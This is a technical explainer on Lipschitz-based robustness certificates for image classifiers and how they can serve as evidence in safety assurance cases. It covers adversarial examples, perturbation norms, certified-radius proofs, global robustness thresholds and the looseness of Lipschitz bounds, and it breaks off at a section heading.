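# Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certificates as Safety Evidence for Image Classifiers

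## What is being certified, and what is an assurance case?

A Lipschitz-based robustness certificate is a proof that, for one image and one classifier, no change to the image below a stated size can alter the class the classifier picks. Such proofs interest engineers who build perception systems, the parts of a vehicle or robot that interpret camera images, because these engineers must convince other people that the system is safe enough to use. They try to do this with a structured argument called an assurance case. Certificates grew out of machine-learning research on classifiers that tiny changes can fool, while assurance cases come from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, so a proof that satisfies the researchers may be of little use to the engineers.

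### The classifier

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a list of pixel values and its output is a list of scores, one for each class; the class with the highest score is the prediction. Take a classifier in a vehicle that has to tell stop signs from other signs. Suppose it receives a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The input is then a list of 3,072 numbers. Suppose also that for one such picture "stop" scores 4.0, "speed limit" scores 2.5 and every other sign scores less. The prediction is "stop", and the margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up, is 1.5. (The sign classifier and its figures are invented, here and below.)

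Training produces this function by adjusting the network's internal weights until the predictions fit a large set of labelled pictures. It does not specify how the scores behave between and around those pictures.

### Small changes that flip the class

Two groups independently found how badly the scores can behave there. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) treated the matter as a security problem. The attack started from a correctly classified input and changed it in small steps, each in the direction that lowered the classifier's score fastest, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. The classifier soon labelled a handwritten 3 as a 7, although it looked only faintly like one. The more serious target was the detection of malicious PDF files. Against a linear support vector machine, a simple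 classifier that adds up weighted features, adding five to ten keywords got a malicious file through almost every time.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it, and they found a change that worked for every sample they tried with every network they studied. In one set of photographs, the altered versions look the same as the originals to a person, but the network labelled them all "ostrich".

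The most useful result for safety engineers in "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" is a comparison of crafted changes with random noise. One network misread 2% of unaltered handwritten test digits. Crafted changes with an average root-mean-square size of 0.062 per pixel raised the error to 100%. Random noise of almost the same size, 0.06, raised it to 2.2%.

One objection is that the problem seems to concern security alone, since accidental noise hardly ever pushes an image in the bad directions. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) makes the usual distinction that security protects a system against intentional attacks and safety protects it against unintended mishaps. It also suggests that common corruptions of an image may matter more for safety than crafted ones. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) remark in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that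 real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) presents a use case whose safety argument excludes adversarial attacks as not relevant, provided that a team with the right expertise approves the reasoning. The use case still requires robustness to sensor noise, poor light, bad weather, partial occlusion, and dust or droplets on the lens.

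The argument for worst-case analysis when there is no attacker is that random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that fails one time in a billion with one that never fails. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the difference. Yet a single camera running at 30 frames a second records a billion frames in a little over a year, and a thousand such cameras do in about nine hours. A proof that covers every change up to a given size covers accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the networks that later sections describe, uses the word "attack" for brevity but notes that the mathematics doesn't require intent.

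If no change of a given size can flip the class, then no noise of that size can. But the existence of a change that flips the class implies very little about noise of the same size, as the 2.2% shows. A worst-case proof can therefore support a safety claim about accidental disturbances, while the lack of one is weak evidence against that claim.

### Measuring a change

All of this depends on what counts as small. The perturbation size, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change under consideration, and it has a meaning only together with a norm, a rule for turning a list of pixel changes into one number. Two norms dominate the literature. The Euclidean or L2 norm squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. The L-infinity norm takes the largest single change and ignores the rest. If three pixel values change by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, then

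- the L2 size is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05;
- the L-infinity size is 0.04.

The two norms give similar sizes for a change to three numbers but can differ widely for 3,072. Brightening every value in the stop-sign picture by 0.01, which a person would hardly notice, has an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55. Changing one colour value of one pixel by 0.55 has the same L2 size but leaves a visible dot. So "stable up to 0.5" describes quite different sets of pictures depending on the norm. L2 size also depends on the number of pixels. The crafted changes of 0.062 per pixel that Szegedy and colleagues found have an L2 size of about 1.7 over the 784 pixels of a digit.

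Neither norm describes what weather or dirt does to a picture. Carlini and colleagues call the restriction to norm-bounded changes "highly limited" but defend it, arguing that a classifier that fails against these changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, likewise treat this kind of robustness as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. These arguments treat robustness to small pixel changes as necessary for safe use but do not show that it is sufficient.

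### How fast the scores can move

The Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive a function is to its input. For a function f of one variable, it is the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The function f(x) = 3x + 1 has L = 3, since moving the input by 0.1 always moves the output by 0.3. The sine function has L = 1. It is nearly flat around its peaks, but the constant has to hold everywhere, so the steepest stretch of the curve decides it. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant over all numbers, because it gets steeper without limit; between 0 and 1 its constant is 2.

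For a classifier, x and x′ are pictures, f(x) is the list of scores, and norms replace the absolute values. The inequality applies only to the scores, which change gradually. As Brau and colleagues explain, the predicted class jumps when a picture crosses from one class to the next, and a function with jumps cannot have a Lipschitz constant. Combining the constant with the margin gives a guarantee about the class. If "stop" leads by 1.5 and the constant limits how fast the scores can change, the picture must move at least a certain distance before the runner-up can catch up. Within that distance, called the certified radius, the predicted class cannot change.

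In practice nobody knows the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network, so engineers compute a Lipschitz bound, a number that is provably at least as large. A bound can be correct but too large to be useful. For example, the output of 3x + 1 never changes by more than 300 times the change in its input, but the true constant is 3, so a certified radius computed from the bound of 300 would be a hundred times too small. The looseness of a bound is the ratio of the bound to the true constant. Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds, layer by layer, for a well-known image network, and correctly concluded that a small bound rules out adversarial examples but a large bound does not show that any exist.

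### What a certificate proves

A classifier is robust at a picture, for a given ε, if every picture within distance ε of it receives the same class. It is certifiable if a computation on the classifier itself can establish this. Brau and colleagues stress that the two properties are logically independent. Heavy training on distorted pictures may produce a sign classifier that is very hard to fool but offers no way to prove its robustness. A linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, is trivial to certify because a formula gives the exact distance from any picture to the point where the class changes, but it is not robust if those distances are tiny.

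A second distinction, more important for safety, is between a stable prediction and a correct one. A certificate proves only that the prediction is stable. Suppose the sign classifier mistakes a faded stop sign for a speed limit sign by a wide margin. The certificate for that picture will be large, and it will guarantee that the classifier makes the same mistake on every similar picture. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the prediction is made, and Brau and colleagues judge that no current method comes close to supplying it.

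Researchers assess correctness using labelled test pictures. Certified robust accuracy is the share of these pictures that the classifier both gets right and can certify at the chosen ε. Mangal and colleagues prove that this share, measured over the whole population of pictures, is a lower limit on the classifier's accuracy under any changes up to size ε, provided that pictures with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that such changes never alter the true label. A test set only estimates the population figure, with sampling error, so the guarantee applies on the road only to the extent that the test pictures resemble what the camera will see there. The vehicle can also compute a certificate for each new picture and withhold the prediction when the certificate is too small. This shows that each prediction it uses is stable, but not that it is correct, because the new pictures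 have no labels.

A certifier, the program that issues certificates, is sound if it never certifies a picture when some change within the stated size can flip its class. It is complete if it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies Marabou, a verification tool, to small networks for a space application. Marabou can return a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, but on networks with a single layer of ten neurons it always returned a proof or a counterexample. Larger networks can be harder to verify. Complete verification is NP-complete for common network types, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

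Lipschitz certifiers are sound, at least in theory, but incomplete. When one fails to certify an image, an adversarial example may lie nearby, or the bound may be too loose to rule one out. For a safety argument, incompleteness is preferable to unsoundness, which would create false reassurance. But if a certifier fails on too many images, it provides too little evidence to support the argument.

### The parts of an assurance case

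The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system will do what it should in a stated use and setting. Engineers call it a safety case when it argues that the system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is anything that establishes facts, such as test results or measurements. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

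Claims also need a context, because they hold only under specified conditions. For a vehicle, much of that context is the operational design domain: the places, weather, light and speeds for which its makers intend the system. The last part is the defeater, which Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, define as any factor, condition or event that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. Their example concerns a small drone. The claim is that it can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. A case for the sign classifier might contain these lines:

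- Claim: in daylight and dry weather, camera noise does not make the classifier misread a stop sign.
- Evidence and argument: measured noise stays below an L2 size of 0.5, and the classifier reads every stop sign in the test set correctly with a certified radius above 0.5, so noise cannot flip them.
- Defeater: unless stop signs on the road look different from those in the test set.

The defeater removes a reason for believing that the classifier won't misread signs, but it does not show that the classifier misreads any. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls this an undercutting defeater, as opposed to a rebutting one, which is a reason to think the claim false. A recorded drive on which noise made the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit would be a rebutting defeater. If the certifier is sound, no counterexample exists within the certified radius, so that part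 of the case cannot be rebutted. The remaining doubts concern the choice of norm, the measured noise, the labels and the sample of signs.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, compare a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system. They want developers to raise doubts deliberately, to guard against confirmation bias, and to record the outcome of each. If investigation confirms a defeater, the developers must change the case, and possibly the system, or openly accept the flaw as a residual risk small enough to tolerate. If investigation refutes it, the record stays in the case for later readers who may have the same doubt.

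Proofs have a recognised place in this scheme, since Lee and colleagues list formal methods among seven families of evidence. But the sign classifier is only one component of a vehicle, and Mangal and colleagues describe the question of whether a robust model makes the larger system safe as relatively unexplored. They offer two encouraging observations from studies of camera-guided systems. More accurate perception has allowed stronger formal guarantees for the whole system, and models trained with robustness in mind tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are locally robust. The second observation is a correlation, and a large gap remains between "this picture keeps its label under small changes" and "this vehicle stops at stop signs". A proof of local stability may still support a safety claim between those two that is useful to a safety engineer.

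## How does a Lipschitz bound turn a confidence margin into a guarantee?

The certified radius of a picture is its margin divided by the Lipschitz bound and by a small factor that depends on the norm.

### The certificate and its proof

Let F(x) be the list of scores for a picture x, and let L be a bound on the Lipschitz constant of F, using the L2 norm for both pictures and lists of scores. Let δ be a change to the picture, with L2 size ‖δ‖. The argument compares the top class with any rival.

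1. The Lipschitz inequality limits the movement of the whole list of scores to L · ‖δ‖.
2. Suppose the top score changes by a and the rival's score by b. The gap between them changes by a − b. Because (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)², the size of that change is at most √2 · √(a² + b²).
3. The whole list moves by at least √(a² + b²), since a and b are two of its entries. So the gap shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖.
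4. The rival stays behind as long as this amount is less than the gap. The runner-up has the smallest gap, so a change too small for the runner-up is too small for every other class.

The result is

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L),

and no change smaller than this can alter the predicted class. The √2 reflects the most damaging case, in which the top score falls by some amount t while the runner-up's rises by t. The gap then closes by 2t, but the list of scores has moved only √(t² + t²), or √2 · t.

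Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first formal guarantees for individual inputs, based on how steeply the scores change near each input. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the formula above, which needs only one constant for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues had already computed such constants, but a constant guarantees nothing about a particular image without that image's margin.

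Suppose a retrained version of the sign classifier has L = 1 and gives one picture a score of 0.60 for "stop" and 0.26 for "speed limit". The margin is 0.34, and the certified radius is 0.34 / 1.414, or about 0.24. This is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest picture that the classifier labels differently; the true distance may be much larger.

### Other norms

The same argument works in any Lp norm, the family that includes L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L-infinity. Only step 2 differs, because the norms measure the size of a simultaneous change in two scores differently.

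| Norm | Most the gap can close when the scores move by t | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | t | margin / L |
| L2 | √2 · t | margin / (√2 · L) |
| L-infinity | 2t | margin / (2L) |

In L1, the movements of the two scores can total at most t, so the gap can shrink by at most t, whereas in L-infinity each score can move by the full t, so the gap can shrink by 2t. Brau and colleagues give the general formula, margin / (2^(1/q) · L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q comes from Hölder's inequality, which generalizes the algebra in step 2. For L2, q is also 2, so the factor 2^(1/q) is √2.

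The constant L depends on the norm, so an engineer can't use an L2 constant in the L-infinity formula. The engineer can convert the radius instead. In an image of 3,072 values, an L-infinity change of size s has an L2 size of at most s · √3072. The L2 radius of 0.24 therefore covers every L-infinity change up to about 0.0043, roughly one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Applying the L-infinity formula directly gives weak certificates for ordinary networks. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied networks that alternate weighted sums with simple activation functions, where each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For inputs of d values, they constructed simple datasets on which no such network can certify a radius above 1/(2d). A different kind of function, also with a Lipschitz constant of 1,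 certifies a radius of 1/2 on the same data.

### One constant for each pair of classes

The proof allows for a worst case that may never happen. It lets the top score fall as fast as possible while the rival's score rises as fast as possible, yet two scores in a real network often rise and fall together, because they depend on the same features of the picture. A sharper certificate bounds the gap itself. For each rival j, let L_j be a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the top score and the score of j. Then

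certified radius = the smallest value, over all rivals j, of (gap to j) / L_j.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the early layers of a network reduce the picture to two features, u and v, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the last layer computes

- "stop" = 3u + v
- "speed limit" = 3u − v.

The pair of scores has a Lipschitz constant of √18, or about 4.24, mostly because of u. But u raises both scores equally, so it can't change their order. The difference between the scores is 2v, which has a constant of 2. For a margin of 1.5, the single-constant formula certifies a radius of 0.25, while the pairwise formula certifies 0.75. A third-place class can set the radius instead of the runner-up if its gap to the top class can close fast enough.

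Tsuzuku and colleagues did this kind of calculation in their experiments by multiplying a constant for the earlier layers by the size of the difference between two classes' weights in the last layer. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) starts with a cruder rule that adds the separate constants of the two scores, then replaces the sum with a constant for the difference between the scores. Hein and Andriushchenko worked with pairs of classes from the start, and showed that for linear classifiers the pairwise radius is exactly the distance to the nearest change of class.

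Their constants were also local. They took the steepest slope within some distance R of the picture, rather than the steepest slope anywhere, and capped the certified radius at R because the slope could be greater outside that region. They argued that an ideal classifier is almost flat within each class and steep only between classes, so a constant for the whole input space reflects the steep zones and is a poor measure of the slope around the pictures that matter. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

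Leino and colleagues answer that training can remove much of the advantage of local constants over a global one. They prove that if local constants certify a finite set of images for one classifier, another classifier exists that gives those images the same classes and certifies all of them with a single global constant. The second classifier spreads each steep transition over the whole space between the classes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier. Still, the practical case for a global constant is strong where a vehicle must certify every camera frame, because engineers compute it once, whereas a local constant needs a new calculation for each image.

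### How much margin is enough?

An engineer often starts with a perturbation size and wants to know what margin to require. Rearranging the L2 formula gives the minimum certified margin:

minimum certified margin = √2 · L · ε.

Research on L2 certificates commonly uses ε = 36/255, or about 0.141, which is equivalent to changing a single colour value by 36 brightness steps. With L = 1, an image needs a margin of at least about 0.20 to be certified at this ε. The stop sign above has a margin of 0.34, so it is certified.

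Now suppose the best bound anyone can prove for the same network is 10. The network is no easier to fool, but the same scores now certify a radius of only 0.024, and the minimum margin needed for certification rises to 2.0. The stop sign's margin is now far below the minimum, purely because the bound is loose.

A classifier's reported confidence proves nothing about robustness unless L is also known. Most classifiers convert scores into percentages with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. A softmax confidence of 99% means that the top score leads the runner-up by at least ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. That lead certifies a radius of 3.2 if L is 1, but only 0.003 if L is 1,000. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that wrong answers to crafted pictures typically come with high confidence too.

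Rescaling the scores shows the same thing from another side. Multiply every score in the example by 10, so that "stop" has 6.0 and "speed limit" 2.6. The order of the classes stays the same for every picture, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. The margin is now 3.4, but the Lipschitz constant has also grown tenfold, and the certified radius is still 0.24. If these are the only two classes, the softmax confidence jumps from 58% to 97%. Confidence can therefore rise without any gain in robustness, and a margin from one network means nothing next to the L of another. (In the earlier example with a bound of 10, only the bound grew, which is why the radius shrank.)

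For this reason, certifiers normally work with the scores before softmax. They could use the percentages, with a Lipschitz bound that includes the softmax step, but two percentages never differ by more than 100 points, which would cap the certified radius however large the score margin became.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Each certificate so far has covered robustness around a single picture, which is called local robustness. Safety engineers would prefer a guarantee for every picture a camera might deliver. No useful classifier can satisfy the obvious version of that guarantee, which requires any two pictures within ε of each other to receive the same class.

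A global guarantee must make an exception for pictures near a boundary between classes, unless the classifier gives every picture the same class. If we gradually blend a picture classified as "stop" into one classified as "speed limit", in steps smaller than ε, the class has to change at some step. The pictures on either side of that step are less than ε apart but have different classes.

Leino and colleagues' GloRo Nets add an extra class that means "no certified answer". The basic rule for scoring this class adds (K_top + K_rival) · ε to each rival's score and takes the largest result. Here K_top and K_rival bound the Lipschitz constants of the top class's score and the rival's score. The network abstains if the extra class's score is at least as high as the top score.

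For the stop sign with scores of 0.60 and 0.26, L = 1 means that each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. At ε = 36/255, the abstention score is 0.26 + 2 × 0.141, or 0.54, and the network answers "stop". At ε = 0.2, the abstention score is 0.66 and the network abstains, although the √2 formula certifies this image up to ε = 0.24. The basic rule is more cautious because it assumes that both scores can change at the maximum rate at the same time.

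Whenever a GloRo Net outputs an ordinary class rather than abstaining, its prediction is locally robust up to ε. To get a guarantee about pairs of pictures, Leino and colleagues run the test at ε/2. Suppose two pictures within ε of each other received different ordinary classes. Their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both, so the underlying classifier would have to give it both classes, which is impossible. Two pictures within ε of each other therefore cannot receive different ordinary classes, though the network may classify one and abstain on the other.

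A network that always abstains also satisfies this guarantee, so the guarantee is useful only if the network answers often enough. Training discourages abstention by counting it as a wrong label for every training picture. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues reached a certified robust accuracy of 63% at an L2 size of 1.58. How a vehicle should respond when its classifier abstains is a separate design question.

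### The smallest margin that is safe for every input

When L is a global bound, every image whose margin exceeds the minimum certified margin keeps its class under every L2 change up to ε. But this minimum may be much higher than necessary. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) look for the "minimal globally robust bound" for each class, which is the smallest margin such that every input assigned to that class with at least that margin keeps its class under every change of a stated type.

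For L2 changes, this smallest threshold is at most √2 · L · ε, apart from a rounding step. Dividing the minimum certified margin by this threshold would show how much more margin the Lipschitz method requires than necessary. The experiments don't provide that ratio because they cover L-infinity changes and six changes that a person could describe: brightness, contrast, occlusion, altered patches, translation and rotation.

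Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the threshold by searching for the largest margin at which some input's classification can still be flipped. They put two copies of the network into one optimisation problem, one for the original input and one for the changed input. Each unit in a typical network passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so it adds a yes-or-no variable to the problem in each copy. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables, so the second copy can make the problem much slower to solve.

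Their program, VHAGaR, bounds the threshold from both sides. Each successful attack raises the lower bound, and each part of the search space that the solver rules out lowers the upper bound. If time runs out, the threshold lies between the two bounds. VHAGaR also saves time by using relations between the copies. For example, a black square over one corner leaves most pixels unchanged, so many units must have the same value in both copies.

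The test networks had between 20 and 2,077 neurons and classified handwritten digits, clothing or small colour photographs. With three hours per problem, VHAGaR's two limits ended an average of 1.9 score units apart. The verification tool Marabou, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen adapted to the same task, left an average gap of 154.7. Testing with 70,000 dataset images can only give a lower limit, and VHAGaR's lower limits were on average 9.2 times higher. Some of that difference may come from noise-like inputs that no camera would produce, since VHAGaR searches every possible combination of pixel values.

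The thresholds also vary greatly between pairs of classes. In one digit classifier, a margin above 2 guaranteed that a black square near the centre could not turn a 5 into a 4, but ruling out a change to a 0 required a margin above 13. A single threshold for all pairs must be as high as the largest pairwise threshold.

Other researchers use "global robustness" for a different property. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu) bounds the largest change in a network's output over the whole input space. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether any two inputs within ε can produce outputs more than a chosen amount apart, and its tests include a traffic-sign dataset. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that such a bound doesn't determine whether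 the class changes. That is true of the bound alone, but combined with a margin it can rule out a change. If no score can change by more than 0.1, the top score can lose at most 0.1 and a rival can gain at most 0.1, so the class can't change when the margin is above 0.2.

### Thresholds on softmax confidence

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) also state a global guarantee, but in terms of softmax confidence, in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. They require that if the classifier gives one input a confidence above a threshold, every input within the stated distance must receive the same class. They too join two copies of the network, and they pass the result to Marabou.

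Marabou can't handle the softmax curve directly, so the 2024 method replaces it with a piecewise-linear approximation. The approximation error is negligible with two classes but can reach 0.17 with three, so certifying a three-class network at a threshold of 0.90 requires proving the property at 0.73. By the same formula, the error would be 0.5 for ten classes. The method is limited to networks with two to five outputs.

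Athavale and colleagues tested networks of up to 50 neurons on tables of personal data rather than images. For a network that predicts credit risk, a search in steps of 0.05 found a threshold of 0.75 in 45 seconds. Such a threshold applies only to the network it was found for. As the rescaling example shows, multiplying the network's scores by 10 would change the threshold without making any decision more robust.

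*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach with a tool called TwoSafe. The tool tracks the possible difference between the two copies layer by layer, and converts the confidence threshold into a gap between scores, as in the 99% example above. The paper also introduces a weaker, symmetric property, which requires two nearby inputs to get the same label only if both have high confidence. This property allows a confident "stop" to turn into a low-confidence "speed limit", because it assumes that the system rejects low-confidence answers.

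The weaker property was easier to prove. On a network with 500 units that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings, TwoSafe proved the symmetric version in 11 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 per reading and a confidence threshold of 0.9. It neither proved nor disproved the original version within two hours. These networks are much larger than those of 2024, but they are still small, and none classifies images.

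The symmetric property resembles the GloRo guarantee about pairs of pictures, but uses low confidence instead of abstention. In Lipschitz terms, it halves the margin each picture needs, from 0.20 to 0.10 in the example with L = 1 and ε = 36/255. The smaller margin gives a weaker guarantee when the camera delivers a picture that already contains noise. If the noisy picture has a margin of 0.20, the clean picture must have the same class. If the margin is only 0.10, the clean picture might have a different class, with a margin too small to be accepted.

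The thresholds therefore cover different sets of inputs and changes:

| Threshold | Inputs it covers | What it rules out | Is it the lowest that works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum certified margin with a local L | One picture | Any change of class within ε | Not usually |
| Minimum certified margin with a global L | Every picture with a larger margin | Any change of class within ε | Not usually |
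| GloRo test at ε/2 | Every pair of pictures within ε | Two different answers, abstentions aside | Not usually |
| Minimal globally robust bound | Every input of one class with at least that margin | Any change of class under one type of change | Yes, if the solver finishes |
| Softmax threshold, original version | Every input in a stated range with higher confidence | Any change of class within the stated distance | Only approximately |
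| Softmax threshold, symmetric version | Every pair of nearby inputs that both have higher confidence | Two different confident answers | Only approximately |

A guarantee over all inputs can be useless if real pictures never reach the threshold. In the 2,077-neuron digit classifier that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested, the average threshold for a rotation of 10 degrees was 79% of the highest margin the network could produce for any input. The highest margins among real digits averaged only 42% of that maximum. For L-infinity changes of up to 0.05, the threshold was 25%, so at least some real digits could pass. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) reports an extreme case on census data, where no valid input could reach the threshold that the search returned for the larger changes. Before relying on a threshold, an engineer needs to measure how many pictures from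 the intended operating conditions exceed it.

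## How is a network's Lipschitz constant bounded, and how loose are the bounds?

Every certified radius so far has depended on a Lipschitz bound L that the examples assumed. In practice, an engineer has to compute L from the network's weights. The method that takes the least computation works for networks of almost any size, but its bound can be more than a thousand times too large. Tighter methods take so much computation that they have mostly been limited to small networks.

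### Multiplying the layers

A network is a chain of layers. If the first layer can enlarge a change at most threefold and the second at most twofold, the two together can enlarge it at most sixfold. Multiplying the constants of all the layers therefore gives a valid Lipschitz bound for the network. Szegedy and colleagues used this product bound in 2013.

Most layers have a linear part and an activation function. The linear part multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, and adds fixed numbers called biases, which cancel out when we subtract the output for one input from the output for another. The activation function then acts on each number separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. It never increases the distance between two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

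In the L2 norm, the constant of the linear part is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector v:

‖W‖ = the largest value of ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖.

The spectral norm of a matrix W is its largest singular value. A matrix turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. For example, the diagonal matrix diag(3, 1) triples the first number in a list of two and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 3.

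For a dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, engineers usually find the spectral norm by power iteration. They start with a random vector, multiply it by W and then by W's transpose, rescale it to length 1, and repeat. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that W stretches most. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the error shrinks with powers of the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest, so the method is slow when the two are almost equal. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a number slightly too small to be an upper bound.

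A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the picture, is also linear, but its matrix is enormous. For the 3,072 values of the stop-sign picture, a layer with 32 filters that keeps the picture's height and width has 32,768 outputs, so its matrix has about 100 million entries, almost all of them zero. Measuring the filter instead of the matrix gives the wrong constant. For example, a filter that averages each pixel with its eight neighbours has nine weights of 1/9, and their L2 size is 1/3. But the layer leaves a uniform picture unchanged except at the edges, so its constant is about 1.

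In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) found a way to run power iteration without writing out the matrix. The gradient of ½‖Wx‖² is WᵀWx, the result of one round before rescaling. Deep-learning software computes gradients automatically, so it can carry out each round using only the layer. Their program, AutoLip, applies this to each layer and combines the results into a bound for the whole network.

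The constants of the activation functions also affect the bound. Luo and colleagues recalculated them for common functions and found that the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, has a constant of 1/4, although earlier work had listed it as 1. Using 1 is valid but makes the bound four times looser at every layer. Using too small a constant is more dangerous because the certificates are then no longer proven. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13, so using 1 understates the product bound by a factor of about 4.3 over twelve layers.

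A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the constant of those layers. If the layers have a constant of 1, the bound for the block is 2, and the bound for 20 such blocks in a row is 2^20, or over a million.

### Where the looseness comes from

The product bound assumes that every layer stretches the same change by its maximum factor. For example, suppose a network has two layers with weights W1 = diag(3, 1) and W2 = diag(1, 3), and a ReLU between them. Each layer has a spectral norm of 3, so the product bound is 9. But W1 triples only the first number and W2 only the second, so no change grows more than threefold. The true constant is therefore 3, and the bound is three times too large. With five such pairs in sequence, the product bound is 9⁵ = 59,049 and the true constant is 3⁵ = 243, so the bound is 243 times too large.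 An image that should have a certified radius of 0.24 would then get one of about 0.001.

Scaman and Virmaux show that the product bound is exact only if each layer's direction of largest output lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. To estimate how much misalignment loosens the bound, they consider matrices that each have one dominant direction, chosen at random. Each activation layer then makes the product bound too large by a factor of about π. With five linear layers and four activation layers between them, the bound is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97. Trained layers are not random and usually stretch several directions strongly, so correcting for misalignment tightens the bound less in practice.

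Another source of looseness is the pattern of active units. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, and while the pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function. The true constant is the steepest slope among the patterns that some input actually produces. Consider the tiny network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

This function is f(x) = x, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, because only one unit is on at a time. A method that allows both units to be on at once adds their slopes and returns 2. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, call the maximum slope over all activation patterns, possible or not, the *formal* global Lipschitz constant. They note that most work on global bounds estimates this number instead of the true constant.

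The biases, as well as the weights, determine which activation patterns occur. The network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x + 1) has the same weights as the one above, but both of its units are on between −1 and 1, so its slope there is 2. Any valid bound that does not use the biases, such as the product bound, must therefore be at least 2 for both networks.

The last source of looseness is using one constant for every input, which Hein and Andriushchenko avoided with their local constants. Even the exact global constant can be far larger than the local constant around a typical image. In an example in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020), replacing a local bound with a global one from the same method shrank the certified radius by 53%.

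### Why nobody computes the exact constant

A network with 100 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns of active and inactive units, too many to check one at a time. Scaman and Virmaux proved that deciding whether the L2 Lipschitz constant is below a given number is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the constant exactly for every network unless P = NP.

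The proof starts from a problem known to be NP-hard, maximising a certain sum of squares over variables between 0 and 1. It uses a network with one ReLU unit per variable, where switching a unit on corresponds to setting its variable to 1. The maximum can then be computed from the network's Lipschitz constant, so a fast method for computing Lipschitz constants would also solve the original problem.

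*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to every Lp norm. For three-layer networks, even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

These theorems all concern the worst case, so they don't rule out methods that do well on many networks. Nor do they rule out networks designed so that the constant is easy to bound, which the next section covers.

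### Treating neighbouring layers together

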